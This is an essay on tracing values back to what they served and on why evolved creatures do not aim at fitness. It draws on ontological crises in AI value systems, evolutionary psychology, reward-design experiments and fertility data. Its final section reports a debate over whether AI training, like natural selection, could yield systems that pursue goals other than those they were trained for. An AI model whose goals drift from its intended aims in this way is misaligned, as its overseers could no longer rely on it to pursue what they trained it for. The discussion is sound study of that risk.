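# Tracing values back to evolutionary fitness, and where the tracing should stop

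## What happens when a value is traced to what it was for?

People value things they believe exist, such as their children, their country, a god, or the good opinion of a dead parent. Sometimes they learn that one of these things does not exist and have to decide what, if anything, should take its place. They often ask what the value was for and keep that instead. Someone who stops believing in God may notice that prayer also gave them fifteen quiet minutes each morning, and continue to set that time aside.

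But the same question applies to the answer. The quiet was for something too, perhaps calm, and calm was for something else. Natural selection shaped the human capacity to value things, so for many values the series of answers seems to end at reproductive success. Yet hardly anyone regards reproductive success as the point of their life. Philosophers and evolutionary biologists have each worked on parts of this puzzle, but the clearest account of how it arises comes from people thinking about the goals of artificial agents.

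### When the picture of the world changes

An agent's world model is its account of what exists and how those things behave, and its goals are about things in that model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the modelled world. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the old function may not assign numbers to any of the new model's states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might aim to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. A quantum model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the agent cannot tell which states it was aiming for.

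De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory to avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's own sense data, even though these remain defined under any change of theory. The agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may learn to tamper with it.

De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the agent's old utility function $U$ from its old model $O_0$ to its new one $O_1$. A map $\phi$ takes each state of $O_1$ to the state of $O_0$ it most resembles, or to a probability mixture of several. Each new state $x$ then gets the value $U(\phi(x))$, averaged over the mixture where there is one. Resemblance depends only on structure, so labels are ignored, and two states match to the extent that they respond to the agent's actions in the same way and produce the same sensations.

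De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares (0.503 to 0.496). The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as one would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values.

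In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) took up that suggestion with the example of a robot that collects spare change. A prankster upgrades the robot's world model to particle physics, and its utility function, which is defined over coins, crashes when it receives particles. Wei Dai thinks humans are in much the same position but have avoided the crash by keeping their everyday model and consulting physics where it helps. The everyday model is built from Self, Other People and Dumb Matter, and it treats a person's pain like a tag attached to that person, which has no counterpart in physics. Wei Dai calls keeping both models clever but doubts that it would work in a future of copied or merged minds, and takes seriously the possibility that there is no principled translation between the two models.

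The reference entry on ontological crises at LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts Wei Dai's post, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as the clear human example. Wei Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of gods, selves, other people and matter is hardly different from the same world with the number of gods set to zero. That seems right about the size of the change in the person's model of the world, but less convincing about the damage to their goals. One commenter on the post objected that it is far harder to cope with a thing's not being real than with its not being fundamental. A coin consists of particles, so the new model still contains something that corresponds to it, but it contains nothing that corresponds to the god. Another commenter pointed out that someone who derived every duty from the single premise "do what God wants" has no premises left after losing their faith.

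### A bowl of food for a spirit

Suppose a woman leaves out a bowl of food every week to please her grandmother's spirit, and then learns that there are no spirits.

John Wentworth raised a case like this in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on how an AI could serve human values when those values are about things in a human world model. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. What should a helper do for this person if there are no ghosts? One possible answer is that nothing is wrong, since there are no unhappy ghosts either. Abram Demski, in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), changes the case to block that answer. In his version, the ghosts of the person's ancestors are central to their morality and explain why they should be honest and diligent and refrain from murdering relatives. Without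 ghosts, the person loses those explanations too. They will end up believing something, but have no confidence beforehand that their first reaction will be a good one.

De Blanc's method gives an odd answer for the woman with the bowl. Suppose the spirit's mood never had any visible effects. Then her old and new models have the same structure, and the only difference is that the state once labelled "food out, spirit pleased" is now labelled "food out". The method ignores labels, so this state gets all the value she placed on a contented spirit, and she should go on filling the bowl forever. Some people do keep up a ritual like this, but as a translation of what she cared about, it leaves out that she put the food out to feed someone.

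The discussion of Wentworth's essay produced a list of four responses open to a person whose belief system justified nearly everything by the happiness of ancestors:

- give up the values that rested on ancestor worship and pursue the few that did not;
- value all the same things, no longer on the basis of ancestor worship;
- value all the same things, with a more abstract notion of "making ancestors happy" that does not require the ancestors to be around;
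- value mostly the same things, with corrections where ancestor worship had warped one's view of what is valuable.

So the woman might put the bowl away, or she might keep filling it because she has come to enjoy it or because her grandmother would have been touched. She might also keep the bowl but drop the feud with the neighbours, which the spirit supposedly insisted on.

Function-based translation gives her a way to choose from the list. When a value's original object is missing from the new world model, she restates the value in terms of what it served. A reader of Wei Dai's post recommended something very similar. When a concept in your moral thinking is hard to translate, you ask why you care about it, and keep asking until you reach concepts that have an obvious counterpart in the new model. If there are still several possible counterparts, you probably need to keep asking.

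### How far down the answers go

The table below shows how the questioning might go for the bowl of food. The links in its lower half are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that any actual custom has this history.

| What she asks about | What it was for | What she might do instead of filling the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving food | Pleasing the spirit | Nothing, as there is no spirit |
| Pleasing the spirit | Keeping faith with the dead | Tend the grave, keep old promises |
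| Keeping faith with the dead | Holding the family together | Hold a weekly dinner |
| Holding the family together | Mutual help among kin | Set up a fund for cousins in trouble |
| Mutual help among kin | More surviving relatives | Pay for their medical care |
| More surviving relatives | Fitness | Whatever spreads her genes best, perhaps egg donation |

She has a reason beyond curiosity to go past "keeping faith with the dead", because that answer also seems to assume that the dead are still there to be let down. If she comes to doubt this as well, she needs the next answer. With each further answer, her new activity has less to do with her grandmother.

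Scholars have seriously proposed links like the lower ones. On one hypothesis, ancestor worship spread as a "descendant-leaving strategy": ancestors who taught their children to recognise distant kin and treat them as close kin left more descendants. Stucky and Gardner (2023), in *Kin selection favors religious traditions*, tested this with a mathematical model and found that selection can favour such a tradition under a range of conditions, but only if people have no other way of identifying distant relatives. If people can use the tradition to identify these relatives while ignoring its call for extra generosity, they do better to ignore that call. In the model, a tradition that makes a woman value every fellow descendant as much as herself always lowers her own fitness. The gain goes to the ancestor, so a chain like the one above might end in the grandmother's fitness rather than the granddaughter's.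 Stucky and Gardner also cite a study from China in which people more involved in ancestor worship married younger and had more children. This correlation would also appear if traditional families simply tended both to worship ancestors and to marry young and have more children.

### What fitness means

Fitness here means inclusive fitness, an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives' reproduction. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote his original definition, which has two steps. The first takes the number of offspring an individual produces and removes the effects of help or harm from the particular individuals around it. The second adds the individual's effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied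 by how closely the neighbour is related to it. The multiplier is one half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings, an eighth for cousins and zero for anyone whose relationship is negligible. The subtraction in the first step prevents double counting. If an aunt's help saves a child, that effect is counted in the aunt's inclusive fitness and not also in the mother's.

Hamilton's rule follows from this way of counting. Selection favours a helpful trait when

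$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring that the helper forgoes, $b$ is the number of extra offspring that the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness. Suppose that helping costs the woman one child she would otherwise have raised and allows her sister to raise three more. Then $rb = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 1.5$, which is greater than 1, and selection favours the disposition to help. If she gives the same help to a cousin, $rb = \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 = 0.375$, and selection works against it. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children.

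Biologists still disagree about how far these ideas can be relied on. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, concedes to critics that the most general version of the rule is close to a tautology and useless for prediction, and that inclusive fitness makes sense as a property of an individual only if the effects of different helpers add together. Birch thinks this is approximately true under weak selection, which Hamilton believed produced complex adaptations. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes Matthijs van Veelen's generalised rule, which has extra terms for effects that do not add together. Wild and West defend the standard measure against a rival, "folk inclusive fitness", which also credits individuals with the help they receive. The dispute doesn't matter much for the woman, because all of these quantities are equally remote from her grandmother.

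Wild and West write that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* designed to maximise fitness. The "as if" is important because the woman's ancestors had affections and habits that tended to help them pass on their genes, without calculating how to do so.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the problem takes the form of a short argument:

1. When the object of a value turns out not to exist, the thing to preserve is what the value served.
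2. Whatever the value served, one can ask what that served in turn, and the new answer has as good a claim to preservation as the last.
3. For values that natural selection shaped, the series of answers ends at fitness.
4. So function-based translation, carried through, tells people to preserve fitness.
5. People do not endorse fitness: they would not accept it as their own aim after informed reflection.
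6. So function-based translation either fails or needs a stopping rule, a rule that says how far to trace before taking the answer as the thing to preserve.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise. Without it, the woman could stop at the first answer that still made sense to her and spend her Sundays at the grave. The premise is appealing because each step from one answer to the next looks the same (this was for that, so keep that), even though "for" does not mean the same thing at every step.

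The change is easier to see with a distinction from biology, which Ernst Mayr drew in 1961 between the proximate and ultimate causes of what organisms do. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) summarises proximate causes as immediate factors such as physiology, and ultimate causes as evolutionary. Mayr's example was a warbler that leaves New Hampshire in autumn. The proximate explanation includes the falling temperatures and shortening days that set the bird off. The ultimate explanation is how warblers came to have a genetic programme that responds to such signals with a flight south. Ultimate causes "have a history", in Mayr's phrase, and were built into the system by many thousands of generations of natural selection (quoted in *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, The Philosophers' Magazine). Mayr insisted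 in a recorded interview for the archive Web of Stories that a full explanation needs both. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, drew a finer division into four problems: what triggers a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved.

The woman's own reasons are on the proximate side. She fills the bowl for her grandmother's spirit in the sense that she means to please it, and she acts out of belief and affection. "For" here refers to a purpose that somebody has. At the bottom of the table, it refers to an effect that certain dispositions had in ancestral populations, which explains why people still have those dispositions, even if nobody ever intended the effect. The middle of the table is less clear, because a custom can hold a family together without anyone keeping it up for that reason, and a woman who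 notices the effect may then make it one of her own reasons.

The two senses also call for different evidence. We can find out what she means by the bowl by asking her, but her opinion would not be evidence of whether such customs helped genes to spread. For that we would need to know about births and deaths among people she has never heard of. New facts also affect the two senses differently. When she learns that there are no spirits, she loses her reason for filling the bowl. But she could learn that close families no longer have more surviving children than scattered ones and still be as fond of her family as before. Even if she had no living relatives to help, the evolutionary explanation of her loyalty to her grandmother would be as good as it is for a woman with many cousins.

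## Why do evolved creatures not aim at fitness?

The end of the chain would be less troubling if the woman with the bowl had wanted fitness all along without knowing it, because we could then find out what she really wanted by asking what each value was for. Some researchers in the 1980s described people in roughly this way. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social behaviour comes from one underlying rule, such as to raise as many offspring as possible. Two papers published in 1990 replied that organisms contain no such rule.

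Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace the mistaken belief that organisms aim at fitness to a confusion between a process and a mechanism. Natural selection is a process that makes some designs more common than others over many generations. An organism contains mechanisms, and some of these do pursue goals, in that they adjust behaviour until the world matches a state the organism represents internally. Because selection looks a little like the pursuit of a goal, people can easily assume that its "goal" is also the organism's. According to Tooby and Cosmides, an organism carries out the programs it inherited, and its present surroundings only supply the inputs.

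One example is incest avoidance. People seem to lose sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in the first years of life. Among our foraging ancestors those companions were often siblings, so the loss of interest prevented inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later showed no sexual interest in each other. They would have made suitable partners, and they knew they weren't siblings. A creature that aimed at fitness would have taken this into account, but the mechanism responds to a shared childhood whether or not the children are related.

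Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, adds that the goal of maximising fitness exists "neither in the design nor in the designer". Organisms don't have this goal, and natural selection is not a person who wanted them to have it, so it is misleading to describe people who reproduce less than they could as having gone off track. The woman with the bowl isn't disobeying an instruction to spread her genes when she spends her Sundays at the grave, because nobody gave her one.

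### A taste bud and a screwdriver

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gave the best-known short statement of the idea in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, now on the site Read the Sequences. An adaptation-executer acts on traits that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not those traits help now, and does not calculate its own fitness. The essay cites a longer work, Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, as its source.

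Yudkowsky begins by using a screwdriver to separate four things that people tend to confuse. The cause of the screwdriver is a designer who imagined it turning a screw. Its shape is an arrangement of matter. Its consequences include whatever happens when somebody uses it, such as a cut hand when the blade slips. Its meaning depends on who is holding it. A murderer may buy it as a weapon and drop it, and a child may pick it up and use it as a chisel. Only the shape is in the screwdriver, so a Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, even though it was designed to drive screws.

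The same four things are distinct for a taste bud. Its cause is a long series of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to brain circuitry that makes the organism want more of whatever it has just eaten. To illustrate its consequence, Yudkowsky imagines a modern person who likes chocolate, plans to get more of it, eats it, gains weight, goes on fewer dates and has fewer children. No data support this story, but the argument only requires that the consequence can differ from the cause. The eater decides what eating chocolate means. Yudkowsky likes the taste, wishes that chocolate did less harm, and would accept a change either to the chocolate or to his own biochemistry.

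### Many wants instead of one

*Thou Art Godshatter*, a companion essay by Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical creature that does aim at fitness. It would eat because it had worked out that food helps it to reproduce, and it would give up sweets as soon as they did more harm than good. It would have no interest in sex with contraception. After menopause, females would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became too ill to be of net use.

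Tooby and Cosmides argue that an all-purpose fitness maximiser could not exist. To choose well, a creature needs cues that go with some outcomes more than others. But a cue that goes with a good outcome in one environment goes with a bad outcome in another, so a rule that had to work in every possible environment could not rely on any cue, and its choices would be random. Symons makes a similar point with an analogy borrowed from an opponent, Paul Turke. He compares a creature whose only rule was to maximise fitness to a chess program whose only rule was "win".

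These arguments rule out a creature that has only the goal of fitness, but not one that also knows a lot about its own world. Real chess programs likewise contain much more than the aim of winning. Yudkowsky accepts that such a creature is possible in principle, because the information about the ancestral past that is implicit in our tastes and urges could be turned into explicit beliefs, and the creature could reason from those. We need another explanation of why humans are not like this.

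Evolved creatures do not aim at fitness partly because an act's effects on fitness come too long after the act. An animal eats an apple in autumn, stores the sugar as fat, lives through the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. It cannot foresee any of this when it bites the apple. Animals that learn from rewards need the reward to come soon after the behaviour, and a sweet taste does. Animals learned this way for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the food, sex and allies they already wanted.

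Selection was also unlikely to replace all of an animal's wants with the single aim of fitness. A mutation can make an animal like sugar slightly more, and the change spreads if it helps. To produce an animal that aimed at fitness, mutations would have had to supply a concept of fitness, knowledge of what promotes it, and a way for that knowledge to control behaviour. Each would have been of little use without the others. An animal that had the aim but knew little about kinship or nutrition would have done badly. Even humans had no concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century. Selection therefore left us with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", among them wants for sweetness, status, music and the company of our children.

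A simple rule can produce behaviour that suits the circumstances, so such behaviour is not evidence of a hidden aim. Cleaner fish of the species *Labroides dimidiata* typically begin life as females, and one becomes male when it is the largest in its group. As Tooby and Cosmides describe the rule, it refers only to relative size, even though the change looks like a shrewd decision about how to have the most offspring.

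### Sweet food, nine times in ten

The explanation so far covers only what selection could easily produce. But an invented example shows why a creature able to judge its own fitness might not have done better even if it had evolved.

Suppose creatures often choose between a sweet food and some other food, and the sweet food is better for their fitness 90% of the time. One kind of creature, the calculator, works out each time which food is better for its fitness, and is right 70% of the time. Another kind, the sweet-lover, likes sweet things and always takes them. Over 1,000 choices, the calculator chooses well 700 times and the sweet-lover 900 times. The taste for sweetness spreads, although the sweet-lover has no idea why sweet food is good for it.

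With these numbers, the calculator could not do better than its rival by combining the general rule with its own judgement. The other food is better on 100 of the 1,000 occasions, and the calculator recognises 70 of them. The sweet food is better on the remaining 900, and the calculator gets 270 of those wrong. It therefore judges that it should pass up the sweet food on 340 occasions, and it is mistaken on 270 of them, or 79%. A calculator that knew all this would ignore its own judgement and take the sweet food every time, as its rival does, but it would first have to know that the sweet food is better 90% of the time.

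If the world changes so that the sweet food is better only 30% of the time, the calculator still chooses well 700 times in 1,000, but the sweet-lover does so only 300 times. The sweet-lover keeps taking the sweet food because nothing in it responds to the change. Genes for the taste may become rarer over the generations, but each individual that inherits the taste keeps it. Saccharin is a real example. As Tooby and Cosmides point out, it has the taste that once reliably indicated nourishment but provides none. Symons cites a report on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently encountered tobacco and cannabis. Some Efe would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk home again for a supply that lasted twelve hours.

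In the example, the taste does better as long as sweet food is the better choice more often than the calculator is right. The calculator does better when its judgement is good, when sweetness is a poor guide, or when conditions change too fast for selection to adjust the taste. If periods at 90% and periods at 30% each take up half the time, the sweet-lover is right 60% of the time on average. It falls behind the calculator once the 30% periods take up more than a third of the time. A real calculator would need a larger advantage than this to make up for the drawbacks of a large brain. Human brains use a lot of energy, and babies' large heads make birth dangerous for their mothers.

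### A taste as a correction for bad judgement

But why couldn't the creature simply be born knowing how often sweet food is better? The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, built a model around this kind of question. In the model, an agent makes a single choice, for example whether to eat something that is risky to get. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability $p$, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. If it refuses, it succeeds with probability $q$. It cannot see $p$ and $q$ directly, but it receives a signal about each, $s_p$ and $s_q$, and turns the signals into estimates by a rule $\phi$. It gets a utility of 1 from success and a further utility $y$ from the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. So it accepts when

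$$\phi(s_p) + y > \phi(s_q).$$

If $y$ is zero, the agent cares only about success, which stands in for fitness. If $y$ is positive, the agent also likes eating for its own sake. Mutations produce agents with different values of $y$, and the value that leads to the most successes takes over the population.

The crucial assumption is that the agent must use the same rule $\phi$ for every signal, although some signals deserve more trust than others. If selection could supply the right rule for each signal, there would be no need for a taste. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption by arguing that mutations can easily make some agents like carrots more than others do, and selection then favours whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the reason. Mutations that build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body are vastly harder to produce. Samuelson and Swinkels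 note that humans seem to be born with some grasp of grammar, but a fairly complete account of basic grammar takes only a couple of dozen pages. Even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands, and would probably guide people less well than their tastes do. Individuals cannot make up the difference from experience either, because nobody lives long enough to learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births, or that famine can follow many generations of plenty.

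Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for all signals is too crude to be literally true. They need only the weaker claim, which is hard to deny, that an agent's ways of forming beliefs don't distinguish between all the situations it meets.

To state the result, let $\Delta = p - q$ be the true advantage of accepting, and let $\delta = \phi(s_p) - \phi(s_q)$ be the agent's estimate of it. The value of $y$ that brings the most successes satisfies

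$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0.$$

An agent with utility $y$ is undecided exactly when its estimate is $-y$. The equation requires the two options to be equally good on average in those cases, so $y$ should be zero only if the options are equally good on average whenever the agent thinks they are. An agent that reads its signals correctly does best if it wants only success, but one that misjudges close cases does better with an added liking or aversion.

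In the paper's numerical example, the agent sees $p$ exactly, and $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance $q$ that refusing succeeds is always $\tfrac{1}{3}$, but the agent's signal about $q$ is pure noise. The best value of $y$ is then $\tfrac{1}{3}$. An agent that cares only about success succeeds 50% of the time, and one that also has the taste succeeds 52.5% of the time. An agent that knew $q$ would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste makes up a little under half of the difference.

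The model also implies that the strength of a want reflects only the part of its object's contribution to fitness that the creature would otherwise misjudge in close cases, not the whole contribution. Samuelson and Swinkels illustrate this with snakes and mushrooms. Suppose each crossing of a swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snake bite, and otherwise the walker notices nothing, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 eaters and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but most people who eat one learn to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp safely learns nothing and keeps crossing it until a snake bites. A strong fear of snakes is therefore more useful than a strong fear of mushrooms. Rayo and Robson, in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, likewise reject the common view that the intensity of a preference is proportional to what it adds to fitness. So even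 if the woman with the bowl could trace every value to its evolutionary origin, she could not use the strength of her feelings to judge how much each had contributed to fitness.

### The best reward for a short life

Unlike Samuelson and Swinkels' agent, which makes only one choice and never learns, the simulated agents in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) learn throughout their lives. They use reinforcement learning, which means they find out by trial and error which actions bring them the most of a numerical reward. Singh and colleagues defined fitness separately, as a score for an agent's whole life, and searched for the reward that led to the highest fitness.

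In the first experiment, the agent lives on a six-by-six grid. Barriers divide the grid into four rooms with gaps between them. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one world to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one point to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

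Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 different rewards, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Some rewards simply followed fitness, with one value for steps without hunger and another for all other steps. Many other rewards outperformed the best of these. The table shows the best reward overall and the fitness gained in each condition.

| The agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
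| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter most, because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. Thirst makes no difference to the fitness gained in those rows, but the best reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty, so it penalizes thirst for its own sake. Every reward that beat the fitness-based ones included some such penalty, but when a reward made being free of thirst too attractive, agents drank so much that they didn't eat often enough.

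The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and no food appeared until halfway through, so nothing they did in the first half could directly add to their fitness. The best of the 54,000 candidate rewards penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half-open than when it was not. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives learning to open boxes, in what looked like play, and began eating as soon as the food arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

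The candidates included rewards that copied fitness, so the search could have returned one. The result does depend on the agents having limited time to learn. With unlimited time, their learning method would converge on the best behaviour for whatever reward they had, and they would no longer need a dislike of thirst to get them to the water. The experiments also provide little evidence about how real animals came by their wants, because the computer tried every candidate in turn, while selection can work only with the mutations that arise. They add to Samuelson and Swinkels' result by showing that an agent can need extra wants because its life is short, even if experience would eventually correct all its mistakes.

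### The chess program

One objection is that a creature can both execute adaptations and maximise fitness. A chess program such as Deep Blue executes instructions, and it also tries to win. Executing instructions is how it plays, and trying to win is why it makes the moves it does. Perhaps organisms likewise maximise their expected fitness *by* executing adaptations. On this view, somebody who eats too much chocolate has expectations that match the modern world poorly, just as a chess program can misjudge a position and lose.

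The objection is right that the two descriptions can both be true of the same thing, but whether they are depends on what is inside it. Chess programs use rough guides, such as the number of pieces on each side, which resemble our tastes. They use these guides when they cannot search to the end of the game. But they also recognise checkmate, and they choose it over capturing any number of pieces. Now imagine a program that counts pieces and cannot represent checkmate. It might beat many weak players, since a player with more pieces usually wins, but given the choice, it would take the queen rather than give mate. A programmer might have kept this program because it won more games than its rivals. Winning would then explain why the program exists, but the program would not be trying to win.

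People resemble the second program. Someone who learns that saccharin contains no nourishment usually still likes the taste. To claim that they are maximising expected fitness, we would have to say they expect nourishment from it, even though they know it has none. If "expectation" can mean this, the claim fits anything an organism might do, including suicide before having children, and no longer helps us predict what the organism will do.

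Biologists can still speak as if evolved creatures aim at fitness. Tooby and Cosmides accept this as a way of finding hypotheses, provided researchers remember it is a metaphor.

The same test applies to the desire for children. In *Willpower, Human and Machine* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander writes that knowing why he has a sex drive has not made him want reproduction instead of sex. He does want children, because he likes them and feels some vague moral obligations, but he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. His desire for children is closer to fitness than his desire for sex, but it is still a desire for something other than fitness.

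Natural selection did not give people fitness as a represented goal, so the woman with the bowl will not find it among her aims by asking what each one was for. Whether she ought to adopt it is a separate question. Someone who has read Hamilton could decide to live for inclusive fitness, and that decision would not be wrong just because our ancestors had no such aim. A want is also not worth keeping just because selection left us with it. Someone with a strong taste for sugar, for example, may have good reason to wish it were weaker.

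## Do people want reproductive success?

If the woman with the bowl decided to live for her inclusive fitness, tracing her values back to it would not harm her. The fifth premise of the argument against function-based translation is that people do not endorse fitness, so the argument depends on her refusing to live for it.

This premise concerns what people would choose if they fully understood fitness. It is easily confused with the claims that people do not maximise fitness and that they do not try to. A person can fail at an aim they have, like a gambler who wants to be rich, or lack an aim that they would gladly take up if someone explained it to them. Birth rates measure results, so they are only indirect evidence of people's motives, and even weaker evidence of what people would choose if they fully understood fitness.

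### Do small families pay off later?

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that women worldwide have about 2.2 children each, or fewer, in 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026). A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman where few people die young, and at a somewhat higher number elsewhere. Humanity is therefore probably below replacement, which has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, while the United Nations projected in 2024 a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In the United States, the fertility rate has reached a record low of 1.6 children per woman (Chamie, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United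 States*, 2026).

Most of these people could raise more children than they do. But fitness also depends on how the children fare, and parents with few children can spend more on each, so a small family could in theory lead to more descendants in the long run. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland of a trade-off between the number of children and their later success.

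In a study published in 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for the same effect among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They gave short interviews to 7,107 men between 1990 and 1993, and longer ones to 1,325 of them (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002, *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*). Men with fewer children did not end up with more grandchildren. Children from small families got further in education and earned more, but they did not have larger families themselves.

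The Albuquerque study stopped at grandchildren. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, went further. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace all their descendants up to the end of 2009. Members of this cohort had 1.7 children on average, while their parents had had 3.2. For each member, Goodman and colleagues estimated

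$$W = \sum_i r_i v_i,$$

where the sum runs over living descendants, $r_i$ is the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, and $v_i$ is the number of further children the descendant can expect at their age. A son of seventy adds almost nothing to $W$. A newborn great-grandchild who can expect two children adds $\tfrac{1}{8} \times 2 = \tfrac{1}{4}$.

$W$ rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children across the whole range, for people from richer and poorer homes alike. If small families led to more descendants in the long run, $W$ would have risen up to some moderate number of children and then fallen. Small families did have other advantages. People from families of seven or more children had school marks a third of a standard deviation lower than people from families of one or two, were less likely to go to university, and earned less. Most of these differences persisted,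 in weaker form, for two more generations. Swedes who limited their families therefore tended to have fewer descendants, though those descendants were more successful.

The study covers one cohort in a country with a strong welfare state, and Bolund (2017) contrasts it with conflicting results from other populations. The people it compares ended up with different family sizes, but they may also have differed in health or temperament. $W$ also leaves out any help that people gave their siblings, but a childless aunt makes up for one missing child only if her help allows her siblings to raise two more. In a cohort that averaged 1.7 children, few aunts can have managed that. So we can be fairly confident that most people in rich countries do not maximise their fitness.

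### Failing at an aim or lacking it

People who have small families might still be trying to maximize their reproductive success. Suppose a couple in Uppsala wanted as many descendants as possible, and believed that two children with university degrees would eventually give them more descendants than six without. Several theoretical models supported that belief before the Swedish data were available. The couple would have behaved the same way as neighbours who wanted two children and never thought about descendants.

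Asking people what they want helps a little. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 how many children a family should ideally have, 45% said three or more and 44% said two. The question was about families in general, and people may want fewer children themselves. Kaplan and colleagues put the modern target at about two, and argue that many educated people fall short of it because they spend years on training and choosing a partner, and then start too late. So low birth rates partly reflect people having fewer children than they hoped for. But people usually hope for two or three, and someone who wanted fitness and had seen the Swedish results would want far more.

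Kaplan and colleagues also explain how people could acquire such a target. Among foragers, nearly all wealth was food energy stored in people's bodies, and women who ate better conceived more easily, so wealth led to more children without anyone having to plan it. Land and money do not raise fertility in this way, so people who strive for wealth and for skilled, well-educated children can get both and still have a small family.

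Most people who could donate sperm or eggs never enquire, and that is better evidence about their motives. In Britain, clinics may use one man's sperm to create children for up to ten families. If each family has one child, he has five times as many genetic children as a man who raises two, for a few hours of his time and without having to raise or support the children. They would be raised by people who badly wanted them, so he would have little reason to think that donating would reduce his fitness. Egg donation takes weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation, but that is still much less work than raising a child.

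Some of them have never thought of it, and clinics turn many applicants away. Others have thought of it and dislike the idea of a child they will never meet, or know that their partner would. In these cases something else outweighs fitness, so fitness may still have some small weight of its own. But a small weight would not justify function-based translation, which would have people give up what they care about whenever fitness required it.

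### Has evolution succeeded with humans?

Several people who write about AI have argued over whether natural selection produced humans who want reproductive success. They are interested because training an AI resembles selection in some respects. If selection for reproductive success produced creatures that want other things, training might also produce AIs that want something other than what they were trained for.

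In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), which is mainly about motives, Nate Soares argues that people regularly trade fitness off against other things. Soares asks readers to imagine that someone offers to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that does what the enjoyment did for their ancestors, such as getting them to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but does it better. The offer can also include just enough extra attractiveness to make up for any partners they might lose by being indifferent to art. Someone who valued only fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, and doubts that readers who hesitate do so out of concern for how many grandchildren they will have.

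Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, replies that only the score matters, measured as the number of gene copies. Cannell estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well by this measure as a typical great ape species. On this view, it doesn't matter that many individuals use contraception, because the species as a whole has been an enormous success.

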